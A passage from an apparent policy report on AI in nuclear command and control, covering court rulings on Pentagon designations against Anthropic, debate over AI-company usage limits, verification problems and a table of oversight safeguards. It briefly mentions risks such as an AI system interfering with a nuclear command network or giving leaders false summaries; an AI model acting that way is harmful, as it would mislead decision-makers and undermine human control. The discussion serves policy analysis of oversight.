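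Courts have ruled differently on two parallel designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

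Neither of the two disputed limits, on autonomous weapons and on spying on Americans, would keep AI out of nuclear advice. If Claude ranked six responses to a Russian troop movement and a president chose one, that would violate neither limit. A limit on autonomous weapons would matter more for an automated launch system. It could also affect missile defence, where interceptors may have to select among incoming warheads faster than a person can. A government might want AI there to stop a nuclear attack, and it wouldn't want to negotiate with a supplier during one.

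Supporters of company limits can argue that developers know their models' weaknesses better than their customers do, and that nobody should have to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe. Participants in the Federation's roundtable wanted AI companies to set voluntary red lines against using their systems in nuclear launch authority. US law in this area, such as section 1638, is thin, so a contract may contain more precise limits than any statute.

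Opponents can reply that citizens elect a government to make these choices and can't vote out a company's executives. Different suppliers would set different limits, and an executive could change them overnight. A military also can't depend on software that its maker might alter or withdraw during a war. The Pentagon could prevent this by running a fixed copy of the model on a network with no outside connection, but the company then couldn't see whether the Pentagon was respecting its limits.

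Competition makes limits set by AI companies fragile, and the Pentagon has already moved most of its classified work on Anthropic's models to other suppliers. A company's refusal to take part may matter to its staff and draw public attention, but it can't stop a government that can use another supplier. If all the leading suppliers set the same limit, it would be much harder to avoid, at least until the government built its own model. A legal limit would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, and Congress could hear secret evidence before setting one. The case for company limits is strongest while Congress hasn't set a legal limit.

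### What outsiders and rivals could check

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can count. In his paper for the roundtable, Panda explains that inspectors can track nuclear material because physics largely determines how much of it matters for a bomb. There is no similar threshold for the computing power behind a dangerous AI system. An LLM in a command centre would be even harder to police, because staff could delete it before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. A state is also unlikely to let a rival inspect its nuclear command system, because the inspectors might learn how to disable it.

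War on the Rocks also argues that even if every nuclear-armed state pledged to keep humans in control, there would be no simple way to verify those pledges. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recognises that international limits on AI would be hard to verify too, and recommends that states manage the risks by imposing limits on themselves.

The safeguards differ in how much they ask others to take on trust:

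| Safeguard | Who inside the country could check it | What a rival could see |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control | Leaders and officers in the chain of command | The wording |
| Tests of people and AI together | Evaluators and cleared congressional staff | The test method, if published, but not the results |
| New approval for each task | Military inspectors | The written rule, at most |
| Records of AI's contribution | Auditors and investigators | Nothing |
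| Fail-safe review | Independent reviewers and Congress | That a review took place, and perhaps a public summary |
| Supplier's limits | Contract officers; the company only in part | The contract terms, if published |

The test methods are the most promising item here for an agreement between rivals. Perry World House points out that the standards for testing commercial AI are already partly public, so diplomats could refer to them more easily than to a classified programme. China and the United States could agree to test any AI that interprets missile warnings with the same published method. Neither could verify that the other had done so, but each would have told its own officers what a proper test involves, and those officers could cite the method if they wanted to stop a bad tool.

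A promise is also easier to believe when breaking it would hurt the state that made it. China has no interest in giving its leaders false summaries, so the United States has some reason to think China will check its own AI tools. A promise to keep checks that slow decisions is harder to believe, because each side may think it gains by dropping a check that the other keeps.

Diplomacy has made little progress. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports a September proposal that builds on the 2024 statement. The proposal describes dangers such as an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network and leaving Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge the other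 government's role. Shanahan hoped a coming meeting between Trump and Xi would begin to turn the 2024 principle into concrete measures. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in November, also calls for security agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

Non-nuclear states have little leverage over how nuclear-armed states use AI. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons and warned about AI in command and warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

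Rivals may do better to seek agreements about forces they can see. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to promise human control and also to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Satellites can show bombers leaving their alert positions or mobile launchers returning to base, but not whether an officer questioned an AI summary. If one side's forces visibly needed hours to prepare a strike, the other would have less to fear from a software mistake, because people on both sides would have time to find it.
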